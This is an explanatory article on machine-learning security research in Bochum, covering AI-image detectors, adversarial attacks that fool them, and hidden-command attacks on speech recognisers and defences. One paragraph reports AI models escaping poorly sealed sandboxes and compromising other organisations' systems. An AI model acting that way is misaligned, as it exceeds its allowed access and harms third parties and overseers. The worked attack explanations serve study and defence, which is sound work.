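# Machine-learning security research in Bochum: Ruhr University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy

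## Who does AI security research in Bochum, and the ideas it rests on

Bochum, a city in the Ruhr region of western Germany, is one of the country's main centres for computer security research. Three organisations there do most of this research. The Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security (HGI) is part of Ruhr University Bochum. The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) belongs to the Max Planck Society, which runs institutes for basic research across Germany. CASA is a cluster of excellence, the German term for a large research programme that won federal and state money in a national competition.

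Most of their work concerns cryptography, hardware, software and the people who use them. A smaller part concerns machine learning, in which a program, called a model, learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers in Bochum look for ways to tell AI-generated images from photographs, attack models such as speech recognisers to see how they fail, and check whether published results about AI in security hold up.

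### How HGI, MPI-SP and CASA fit together

Ruhr University came to IT security through teaching. It started Germany's first diploma course in the subject in 2000 and set up two chairs in 2001, according to the timeline of the Horst Görtz Institute (HGI). The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin took one, and Christof Paar took the other, in embedded security, which deals with the chips and small computers inside products such as cars and bank cards. HGI followed in 2002, with a donation from the foundation of the entrepreneur Horst Görtz. Ruhr University Bochum (2024) gives the year as 2003, but HGI consistently uses 2002. HGI now has around 160 scientists, some of them from the humanities and social sciences, according to its *About Us*.

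The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) is much younger, dating from May 2019. It now has six directors, each with a department. All six belong to CASA, and the research interests in the table come from CASA's team page.

| Director | Department | Research interests |
|---|---|---|
| Gilles Barthe | Principles of Security and Privacy | Program verification, cryptography, formal methods |
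| Meeyoung Cha | Data Science for Humanity | Truth of online information, large language models |
| Thorsten Holz | System Security | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities, security of machine learning |
| Christof Paar | Embedded Security | Cryptographic hardware, physical attacks on real systems |
| Peter Schwabe | Cryptographic Engineering | Design and secure implementation of cryptography |
| Carmela Troncoso | SPRING: Security and Privacy Engineering | Privacy-preserving systems that limit harm to society |

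The university and the Max Planck institute share researchers. Paar holds posts at both, and Schwabe became an adjunct professor at the university in August 2025, according to CASA's *Peter Schwabe appointed APL professor*. HGI also counts 13 MPI-SP researchers as associated members, including every director except Paar, who is a full member.

CASA, which HGI hosts, gives them a common programme. CASA's *Excellence Strategy* lists MPI-SP, the universities of Bonn and Duisburg-Essen, and the Technical University of Berlin as partners. The money comes through the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research. Funding runs from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2032, according to Kremer (2025), *CASA Cluster of Excellence Receives Funding for Another Seven Years*. Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase* puts the award for the second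 phase, which began in 2026, at about €53 million, or roughly €7.6 million a year. (The Horst Görtz Institute's *Research* gives €52 million.) CASA originally stood for "Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries", but the cluster has kept the initials and now goes by "Securing the Digital Society".

### Where AI sits in the programme

CASA divides its work among six research hubs. CASA's *Research* describes them as covering every layer of a digital system, from algorithms and hardware to users and society. CASA names them in this order:

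1. Cryptography in a Quantum World
2. Secure Hardware Environments
3. Trustworthy Systems
4. Distributed and Decentralized Security
5. Human-Centered Security and Privacy
6. Security & Societal Trust in Emerging Technologies

The top of the list still reflects the two chairs of 2001. Hub 6 deals most directly with AI. It covers generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) and extended reality, which includes virtual reality headsets. CASA's *Research Hub 6* lists the problems as misuse, misinformation, legal uncertainty and the growing complexity of the systems. The hub's researchers are to develop AI systems with security built in from the start, as well as safeguards against misuse.

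CASA's *Research Hub 4* deals mostly with blockchains but also includes federated learning, in which many participants train one model together while each keeps its own data. Several hospitals could train a shared diagnostic model this way without handing over patient records. However, a dishonest participant can send in bad contributions, and the others cannot inspect the data behind them.

In its first phase, CASA had only four hubs, for cryptography, embedded security, secure systems and usability. Machine learning belonged to the secure systems hub. CASA's *Secure Systems* describes a plan to use it to recognise unknown attacks and adapt defences to them, so AI entered the programme largely as a tool for defenders. The programme now also treats AI as a source of danger. DFG's *EXC 2092*, the funder's record of the project, lists preventing AI-based voter polarisation and misinformation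 among the cluster's research topics. The research changed before the plan did, since CASA's *Thorsten Holz*, a profile from the first phase, already lists papers on fooling models and on defending speech recognition.

The team page gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of the 41 researchers on it, eight have machine learning or AI in the description of their work, and twelve have cryptography. Five of the eight are at Ruhr University:

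- Asja Fischer, who works on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers
- Ghassan Karame, on the security of machine learning
- Nils Jansen, on safe decision-making by AI under uncertainty
- Veelasha Moonsamy, on security applications of machine learning
- Bilal Zafar, on fairness, explainability and robustness.

Cha and Holz are at MPI-SP, and Konrad Rieck is in Berlin. Counting descriptions probably misses some people. For example, Marcel Böhme's entry is about software bugs, but he shared a 2025 award for a paper on how researchers test machine-learning systems that search for vulnerabilities.

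By its own count, CASA has produced more than 600 publications since 2019, over 200 of them at top-ranked security conferences, and its members have won 14 European Research Council grants. The DFG's record lists ten such grants, perhaps because the record is older. These totals cover all security research, so they don't measure how much Bochum has achieved in AI.

### Fischer, Holz and the link to CISPA

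Two of these researchers matter most for the machine-learning work, and they came to it from different fields. Fischer trained as a machine-learning researcher. She earned her doctorate in Copenhagen, worked in Montréal and Bonn, and became professor of machine learning in Bochum in 2018. In 2025 she shared a prize for the lasting influence of "Difference Target Propagation", a paper on how to train neural networks.

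Holz came from systems security, the study of how attackers break into running software and how to stop them. He arrived at Ruhr University in April 2010, led a group on malware in embedded devices, and accepted the chair of system security in 2012. From 2019 to 2021 he was one of CASA's spokespersons. CISPA (2021) then announced that he would move to Saarbrücken on 1 October 2021. CISPA is the Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre and in some ways Bochum's closest rival. Holz has since returned to Bochum, and the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz* describes him as a scientific director at MPI-SP.

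Holz's years at CISPA are a large part of why some "Bochum" papers list both CISPA and a Bochum institution. After he left, CASA kept him on as an investigator until April 2023. According to CASA's *Cheers for 12 successful years* (2023), he would also keep working at the Bochum computer science faculty until September 2024 so that his doctoral students could finish. For about three years, a student could be writing a thesis in Bochum under a supervisor employed in Saarbrücken, and their joint papers would list both affiliations. Julian Loss, now a professor at Ruhr University, and Jana Hofmann, now at MPI-SP, also worked at CISPA earlier. The affiliations printed on a paper are therefore a better guide to who did the work than the word "Bochum" in a press release.

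### Policy and local application

None of the three organisations makes rules, but HGI has regular contact with people who do. Its board of trustees includes officials from the interior and research ministries and the vice president of the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency. On that board, the officials advise the institute on research direction and strategy, rather than the reverse. Bochum's researchers take part in policy mainly by publishing results and occasionally by signing public statements.

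*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has 420 signatories, including Barthe of MPI-SP and Fischer and Kevin Borgolte of Ruhr University. It responded to a series of disclosures by organisations whose AI models had got out of poorly sealed sandboxes and compromised other organisations' systems. A sandbox is a test environment meant to let a program run without reaching anything outside. BNN Bloomberg covered the letter on 13 October in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026).

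The signatories hold that two remedies are necessary together. One is alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. The other is containment, which limits the damage when it does not. Since nobody can yet predict well what a model will do, they want the freedom a model gets online to depend on how far its developers can rule out a security failure. They make three recommendations:

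- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking ability should adopt strong containment at once, and at first keep those models off the internet altogether ("airgapping").
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for forms of containment that allow more outside access, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

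A company could follow the first recommendation immediately, without any new institution. The other two depend on governments agreeing to create the body and give it powers, and the letter does not explain how they would do so. The three Bochum professors signed as individual scientists, so their signatures do not commit HGI, MPI-SP or CASA to anything.

Ruhr University coordinates DAISY, a project to help companies use commercial AI services without giving away confidential data. Its partners are the universities of Duisburg-Essen and Witten/Herdecke and Bochum's economic development agency. The federal research ministry is paying €1.29 million over three years from September 2026, according to *Using AI Safely in Companies*, from the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust). Ruhr University Bochum's *Interdisciplinary Research Center Presents its Work* (2025) describes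 RC Trust as a joint centre of the three universities of the Ruhr alliance.

When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot to get a summary, the company can hardly find out what happens to the text afterwards. The researchers first want to see how firms use such services and what the risks are. One solution they are considering is a filter that spots confidential information before it leaves the company, then warns the user or blocks the transfer. Psychologists in the project will study how managers and works councils make decisions about AI and whether employees trust it too much or too little. A legal opinion will cover data protection, labour law and the EU's AI Act. The project has only just begun and has no results yet.

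### How an attacker fools a model

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. For images, a perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits how much any pixel value may change. With a budget of 3/255, an attacker may move each pixel by at most three of the 255 steps between black and white, which a person will rarely notice. The attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for a change δ such that the model gives a different answer for *x* + δ than for *x*, while |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

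**Example: a cat becomes a dog**

A very simple model takes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels as input, which is 10,000 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the pixel, and adds up the results. The output is "cat" if the sum is above zero and "dog" if it is below. One photograph of a cat scores +0.5.

The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 3/255 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes that no pixel is already too close to black or white.) Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00012, but all 10,000 together lower it by about 1.18. The new score is −0.68, so the answer is "dog".

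With a budget of 1/255, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.39, and the answer stays "cat". Because the model withstands this budget but fails at another, calling a model "robust" means little without stating the budget.

This was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker had full knowledge of the model's internals, including the sign of every weight. Real neural networks have no single fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction and repeats the calculation from there.

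In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit pictures and read the answers. If the toy model returns its score, the attack is slow but not hard. The attacker submits the original photograph, then a copy for each pixel with only that pixel changed, and notes whether the score rises or falls. After 10,001 queries, the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can proceed as before. If the model returns only "cat" or "dog", the attacker needs a cleverer search, because changing one pixel almost never flips the answer and most of those queries reveal nothing.

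An attacker can also fool a model without querying it, because an adversarial example made against one model can fool another, which is called transfer. Suppose the attacker trains a substitute on similar photographs, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for 80% of the pixels. A change of 3/255 designed for the substitute then pushes the target's score down at 8,000 pixels and up at 2,000. This has the same effect as pushing it down at 6,000 pixels, which lowers the score by 0.71 and still makes the target classify the cat as a dog. If the two models agree on only 70% of the pixels, the score drops by 0.47, and the attack just fails. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection when an attacker can train a similar enough substitute.

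### How to score a detector

In the work on images, a detector is a program that scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

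**Example: three fakes and three photographs**

A detector gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real photographs the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine possible pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake has the higher score in eight of them, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

The AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks the images. Using the detector still requires choosing a threshold above which an image counts as fake. At 0.5, this detector misses one fake and labels one real photograph as fake, so it classifies four of the six images correctly despite its good AUROC.

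Now suppose an attacker alters the three fakes, within some limit, and their scores fall to 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, while the photographs' scores stay the same. A fake has the higher score in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC drops to 0.11. This is worse than guessing, which would give an AUROC near 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector now tends to give photographs higher scores than fakes.

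Reversing every score turns an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89, but this only helps someone who already knows that all the fakes have been through the attack, because the same reversal would lower the AUROC on unaltered fakes to 0.11.

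## Telling AI-generated images from photographs

Researchers at Ruhr University have published two well-known methods for recognising AI-generated images. Both rely on traces that the generation process leaves in a picture, rather than visible mistakes such as a hand with six fingers. The first method, from 2020, looks for regular patterns too faint for people to notice. The second, from 2024, tests how well part of the generator can reproduce the picture.

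### Frequency analysis

In 2020 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce pictures and the other to tell them from real ones. The first network starts from a short list of random numbers and enlarges it step by step, usually doubling the width and height each time. This enlargement, called upsampling, has to fill in new pixels.

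**Example: enlarging a row of four pixels**

A row of four pixels has the values 10, 20, 40 and 30. The simplest way to double its length is to copy each pixel, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 30, 30. The differences between neighbouring pixels are then 0, 10, 0, 20, 0, −10 and 0. Every second difference is zero, whatever the picture shows. Generators smooth the result, which weakens this two-pixel pattern but often does not remove it.

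Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, made the rhythm visible with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly to fine ones that change at almost every pixel. For a greyscale picture *I* of *N* by *N* pixels, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency *k* and vertical frequency *l* is, apart from a scaling factor,

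D(k, l) = Σ I(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)k / N] · cos[π(y + ½)l / N],

where the sum runs over all pixels. In photographs, the strength falls steadily towards the fine patterns, because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours. The researchers, all at HGI, averaged the transforms of 10,000 faces from a GAN called StyleGAN. They found a grid of peaks and too much strength in the fine patterns.

The grid also appeared in dog pictures from four different GANs. To test whether upsampling caused it, the researchers trained StyleGAN three times with different upsampling methods. The grid became fainter as the smoothing became heavier. A simple linear classifier's accuracy also fell, from 98.24% with plain copying to 84.20% with the heaviest smoothing, although a small neural network still reached 100%.

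The best-known result comes from the StyleGAN faces. On a test set of 5,000 photographs and 5,000 fakes, a linear classifier was 100% accurate on the transformed pictures, while the same kind of classifier reached only 75.78% on raw pixels. These files were clean, but a related experiment also tested altered ones. In that experiment, a network had to name which of four GANs had made a picture, or recognise it as real. Its accuracy dropped from 99.64% to 48.99% when the researchers added random noise to about half the test pictures, and to 71.86% when they compressed them instead. Training on similarly altered pictures raised accuracy to 89.56% for noise and 94.83% for compression.

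Frank and colleagues expected the method to stay useful because every GAN had to turn a small input into a large picture. But diffusion models soon replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022), from Ruhr University and CISPA, compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on photographs of bedrooms. The grid had almost disappeared from the diffusion images, except those from a latent diffusion model, which had a fainter version. A simple classifier still detected diffusion images better from frequencies than from pixels, but it was much less accurate on them than on GAN images.

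Existing neural-network detectors for GAN images also did badly on diffusion images. The best of them had an average AUROC of 1.00 on GAN images and 0.914 on diffusion images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of photographs, it caught 99.7% of the GAN images but only 25.7% of the diffusion images. Retraining solved most of the problem. At the same threshold, a detector trained only on diffusion images caught 94.26% of GAN images, while one trained only on GAN images caught 26.34% of diffusion images. The GAN-trained detector probably did worse because it relied on strong traces that only GANs leave.

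Frequency traces are still useful evidence, but few researchers would now rely on them alone. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) explains that the traces depend heavily on the generator's design and that small changes to a picture easily disturb them.

### AEROBLADE: compress, expand, compare

The faint grid in the latent diffusion images pointed to the autoencoder, a part that the other diffusion models did not have. A latent diffusion model removes noise from a small, compressed version of the picture, which needs far less computing power, and then expands the result to full size. The autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into this small version, called a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are both latent diffusion models.

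Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned the autoencoder into a detector. Every picture from a latent diffusion model has come out of the decoder, so it is a picture that the decoder can produce, and it survives another round of compression and expansion almost unchanged. A photograph has no such origin. The autoencoder can only return the nearest picture within its range, and fine detail gets distorted. The procedure has four steps:

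1. Compress the picture with an autoencoder and expand it again.
2. Measure the difference between the original and the result, which is the reconstruction error.
3. Repeat this with the autoencoders of other generators and keep the smallest error.
4. Classify the picture as AI-generated if the smallest error is below a threshold.

In symbols, the score of a picture *x* is the minimum over all autoencoders *i* of d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x))), where E is the encoder, D the decoder and d the measure of difference. The researchers chose LPIPS for d, which feeds the picture and its reconstruction into an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. Comparing responses from the second layer worked best.

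**Example: one fake and one photograph**

Suppose the threshold is 0.03. A fake has errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07 with three autoencoders. The smallest is 0.02, so the detector classifies it as AI-generated and also points to the first autoencoder's generator as the source. A photograph has errors of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.08. The smallest is 0.05, so it passes as real. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers, all at Ruhr University, tested the method on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. The table gives the average precision for four of the generators. To calculate it, one ranks all images from most to least suspicious, finds the share of fakes among the images down to and including each fake, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and guessing gives about 0.5 in this test.

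| Images from | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder | Smallest error of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.997 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the matching autoencoder gives 0.991, while the one from the next version gives only 0.722. Someone checking a picture doesn't know which generator made it, so the realistic case is to take the smallest error across the three autoencoders, which gives 0.978, only slightly lower than the matching one. The drop comes entirely from the photographs, because each now had three chances to get a low error. The fakes' scores stayed the same because the matching autoencoder already had the smallest error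 for all 1,000 of them.

Midjourney's autoencoder is secret, but AEROBLADE detected Midjourney images almost perfectly using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2, probably because the two are similar. AEROBLADE needs no training, whereas the one detector that beat it in the comparison was trained on 400,000 images. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of photographs, AEROBLADE detected 96.3% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and the trained detector detected all of them.

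### Simple backgrounds and other weak points

An autoencoder reproduces a plain surface well whether or not a generator made it. Ricker and colleagues noticed this and warned that AI-generated logos would be harder to detect, but considered them less harmful than realistic images. A real photograph with a plain background can also look AI-generated, which is a more serious error. *HFI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), a paper from LG AI Research, demonstrated this with photographs of Halloween pumpkins, many of them against plain backgrounds.

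Their detector, HFI, calculates the reconstruction error for the picture and for a slightly blurred copy, then subtracts the second from the first. A plain background contributes about the same to both and largely cancels out, which leaves the error due to fine detail. With the Stable Diffusion 1.4 autoencoder, this raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 on GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators. On a collection of faces, the AUROC rose only from 0.729 to 0.753, so neither method was reliable there.

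A later detector, RDD, compares the picture's error with that of a rotated copy, because rotation makes fakes harder to reproduce but hardly affects photographs. It combines this result with a score for how well the diffusion model itself can remove noise from the latent.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt AEROBLADE with a single Stable Diffusion autoencoder and tested it on 1,500 images from the GenImage collection. The rebuilt detector's AUROC was 0.825 overall and 0.807 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, well below what the original results suggest. Resizing images before the test, instead of cropping them at their original size, raised the AUROC for one GAN from 0.528 to 0.911 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.989 to 0.834. Strong JPEG compression lowered the overall AUROC to 0.776.

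This test was partly unfair to AEROBLADE because several of the generators were not latent diffusion models and the full method uses more than one autoencoder. These differences do less to explain the weak result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, since the autoencoder came from the same family. A figure such as 0.978 therefore applies only to the set of images tested and the way they were prepared.

### How the August 2026 attack works

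All three detectors depend on fakes having a lower reconstruction error than photographs. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), two of whom had also developed AEROBLADE, attacked that assumption in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They altered fakes slightly so that the autoencoder reconstructed them badly and the detector classified them as photographs.

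The attack has two versions. The latent-space version changes the picture so that its compressed form moves away from the original one. The pixel-space version increases the difference between the picture and its reconstruction. Both require only an autoencoder, not access to the detector, and anyone who makes a fake with an open model already has the matching autoencoder.

The test used 100 photographs and 300 fakes from Midjourney 5, Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Only the fakes were altered, and all three detectors received the same altered pictures. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, so the detectors did no better than guessing.

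Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret would not help much. An attack designed for one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another, although the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder tended to be the most resistant. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack a little, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it harmed the attack.

The result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests, partly because the sample is small. With 100 photographs and 100 fakes from one generator, chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.08 in either direction, so the exact budget at which a detector fails is uncertain. The overall fall is clear, since it appeared for every detector and every generator.

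The pixel-space version is more effective, but its changes are also easier to see. At a budget of 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered fake was about 0.38 for the pixel-space version and 0.24 for the latent-space version. The researchers describe the latent-space changes as reasonably imperceptible and the pixel-space ones as more apparent, based on similarity measures rather than people's judgments.

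The main tests also used only RDD's image score, not the full detector. In a smaller test on 100 Midjourney images, the full detector resisted better. Its second score was close to guessing on unaltered fakes but improved as the changes grew, because the altered pictures no longer resembled what the diffusion model had learned. This helped considerably against the latent-space version of the attack but much less against the pixel-space version. An attacker facing the full RDD may therefore have to use the pixel-space version, which is more visible.

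Researchers still use reconstruction to detect generated images. *RED* (2026) combines evidence from several stages of reconstruction with features of the original picture, and had the highest average accuracy among the detectors compared on six benchmarks. But some recent generators, such as PixelDiT from November 2025, have no autoencoder, so there is no matching autoencoder for AEROBLADE to use.

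Another approach works better on such generators. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) added a simple classifier to a large general-purpose vision model and trained the classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. The resulting detector reached an average AUROC of 0.988 over ten generators and 1.00 on PixelDiT. It relies mostly on broad and medium-scale patterns rather than the finest ones, which probably explains why it also withstands resizing and compression.

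### How well people do without a detector

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022. The researchers, from Ruhr University, CISPA, TU Berlin and Leibniz University Hannover, kept 2,609 participants after removing unreliable answers. Each participant judged pictures, audio or text. The picture group saw 16 photographs of faces and 16 faces generated by StyleGAN2, in random order, and rated each from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human".

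Average accuracy for pictures was 48.58% in the USA, 45.90% in Germany and 49.93% in China, compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants called most pictures real, and in two countries they did so more often for fakes than for photographs. German participants called 78.64% of the fakes and 70.86% of the photographs real. Accuracy was only slightly higher for audio and text. It was highest for German audio, at 59.15%, perhaps because the German fakes sounded more robotic.

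More trusting people were better at recognising real pictures and worse at recognising fakes. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning showed the reverse. In both cases the gain and the loss roughly offset each other, so these traits affected which mistakes people made more than how many they made.

The result applies to faces shown without context, from a generator that is now old. The fakes had passed a manual check for obvious flaws, which made the task harder than judging random output. But participants knew that some pictures were fake, while people scrolling through a website usually have no such warning.

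### Generated faces on Twitter

In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) measured how common AI-generated faces are among Twitter profile pictures. The team, from Ruhr University, CISPA, the social science institute GESIS and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, collected 14,989,385 profile pictures between 7 and 15 March 2023 and classified 7,723 of them (0.052%) as AI-generated.

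When fakes are this rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. The researchers discarded pictures without a sufficiently large face, which left about 6.45 million. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of these would have produced about 64,000 false alarms, while there were fewer than 8,000 fakes. Existing detectors were not accurate enough because Twitter resizes and compresses every upload. One had an AUROC of 0.947 on the original files and 0.728 after Twitter had processed them. The team therefore uploaded 10,000 known fakes and 10,000 photographs, downloaded them, and trained a new detector on the downloaded copies.

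The researchers estimate that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real and that the detector missed about 3% of the fakes. Because these errors almost cancel out, correcting for both gives about 7,850 fakes, still 0.052%. A larger source of uncertainty is that the detector targeted only faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which uses StyleGAN2, so the count leaves out most pictures from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. The true share of AI-generated profile pictures was therefore probably higher.

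Many of the accounts were clearly part of organised campaigns. More than half were created in 2023, and nine months later Twitter had suspended 52.07% of them, compared with 5.01% of a random sample of other accounts. One spam network had created roughly 2,000 of the accounts, about a quarter of the total, nearly all between 16 and 20 February. A count in a different month could therefore have been quite different. Among 1,000 accounts that were still active a year later, 36.1% posted mainly about politics and 33.1% about finance, mostly cryptocurrency.

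A separate study, *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), sampled about 254,000 Twitter profile pictures on 1 June 2023. It estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts used AI-generated faces. Its method looked for faces in the exact position where StyleGAN2 always places them, so it misses any fake that the user has cropped. Twitter closed the researchers' access to its data that month, so either count is hard to repeat.

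## Testing whether a model withstands an attacker

High accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone is trying to fool it, so researchers in Bochum test models by attacking them. They attacked speech recognition several years before they turned to image detectors.

### Commands hidden in speech and music

A loud sound masks quieter sounds at similar frequencies, making them inaudible, including some that come just before or after it. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sound that nobody would hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same model of hearing to hide commands. Their attack alters a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice, while keeping the changes close to or below the level that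 the original sound masks.

The researchers, all at HGI, attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They had partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo and concluded that it used Kaldi too. The attack was white-box, and they fed the sound files directly into the program instead of playing them through a loudspeaker.

The researchers measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the attacker's command. A low rate therefore meant a successful attack. With no limit on audible changes, the rate was 1.43%, but the noise was obvious. Limiting the changes to at most 20 decibels above the masking level raised the rate to 64.29%. Fitting the command to the most suitable moments in the recording then lowered it to 36.43% and reduced the noise. With a looser limit and more computing time, 98 of 100 attempts on speech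 produced the command without error.

In a soundproof room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody understood a hidden command. In a second test, listeners compared the versions directly and usually rated the original higher, so the noise in the altered recordings was sometimes audible.

### Forcing an attack to become audible

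An attacker who controls the sound can always play the command out loud, so no defence can stop every attack. In *Dompteur* (2021), Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues therefore tried to make successful attacks noticeable. Five of the six researchers were at Ruhr University and one was at University College London.

Dompteur removes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, along with frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which matter little for speech. The researchers then retrained Kaldi on filtered recordings so that it no longer relied on the removed sounds. An adjustable margin lets the filter also remove sounds slightly above the hearing threshold.

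**Example: hiding next to a loud tone**

Suppose a loud tone masks everything up to 40 decibels at a nearby frequency. An attacker can add a signal of 35 decibels there without anyone hearing it. Dompteur with a margin of zero deletes that signal, so the attacker has to exceed 40 decibels. With a margin of 12, the attacker has to exceed 52 decibels, which is clearly audible. (These numbers are invented.)

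Other researchers had broken many earlier defences with attacks designed specifically against them, so Eisenhofer and colleagues gave their own attacker full knowledge of the filter. The attacker tried to make Kaldi transcribe 50 different recordings as "send secret financial report".

| System | Successful attacks | Speech level minus noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
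| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

A negative value means the added noise was stronger than the speech. The paper's headline result, 24.33 decibels more noise, is the difference between the first row and the 12-decibel row, so it is based on only two successful attacks. With no margin, every attack succeeded and needed only about 5 decibels more noise than before.

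The strictest filter also raised Kaldi's word error rate on ordinary speech from 5.90% to 7.83%, about a third more errors. A listening test with 355 people recruited online confirmed that the attacks on Dompteur sounded clearly worse than the original recordings.

Both papers tested sound files fed straight into Kaldi, whereas a real attacker would often have to play the sound through a loudspeaker. By 2021 two groups, one including Schönherr, had designed attacks that still worked after playback in a room. *Disappeared Command* (2022) combined this aim with masking and tried to alter as few syllables as possible. It again assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser. It explains that attacks on sound usually need larger changes than attacks on images, and that larger changes are harder to hide. None of these studies shows how well Dompteur's filter would protect a speech recogniser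 built differently from Kaldi.

### Four image detectors and five attacks

Schönherr later moved to CISPA and took part in a similar test of image detectors. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), Mavali, Ricker and colleagues attacked four detectors without using knowledge of their internals. Three of the researchers were at CISPA and two at Ruhr University. The results below come from the paper's 2026 version.

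Two of the detectors, UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP, use CLIP, a large general-purpose vision model. The other two, Corvi and DRCT-ConvB, are convolutional networks, which depend more on fine detail. The test used 1,500 images, half of them real, from three datasets:

- Synthbuster, which pairs photographs with images from diffusion models
- Chameleon, whose fakes people had mistaken for photographs
- a collection of images generated by GPT-4o, to which the researchers added photographs from Synthbuster.

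The researchers altered fakes to look real and photographs to look fake, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then simulated the processing that images undergo on social media. Medium processing shrank each image to 75% of its size and compressed it. Heavy processing blurred it, halved its size, compressed it strongly and added noise. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and datasets.

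| Attack | Principle | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered images | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Single substitute | Prepared on one other detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble | Prepared on the three other detectors together | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Diverse input | Like ensemble, but with random changes such as resizing during preparation | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
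| Universal | One pattern added to every image | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
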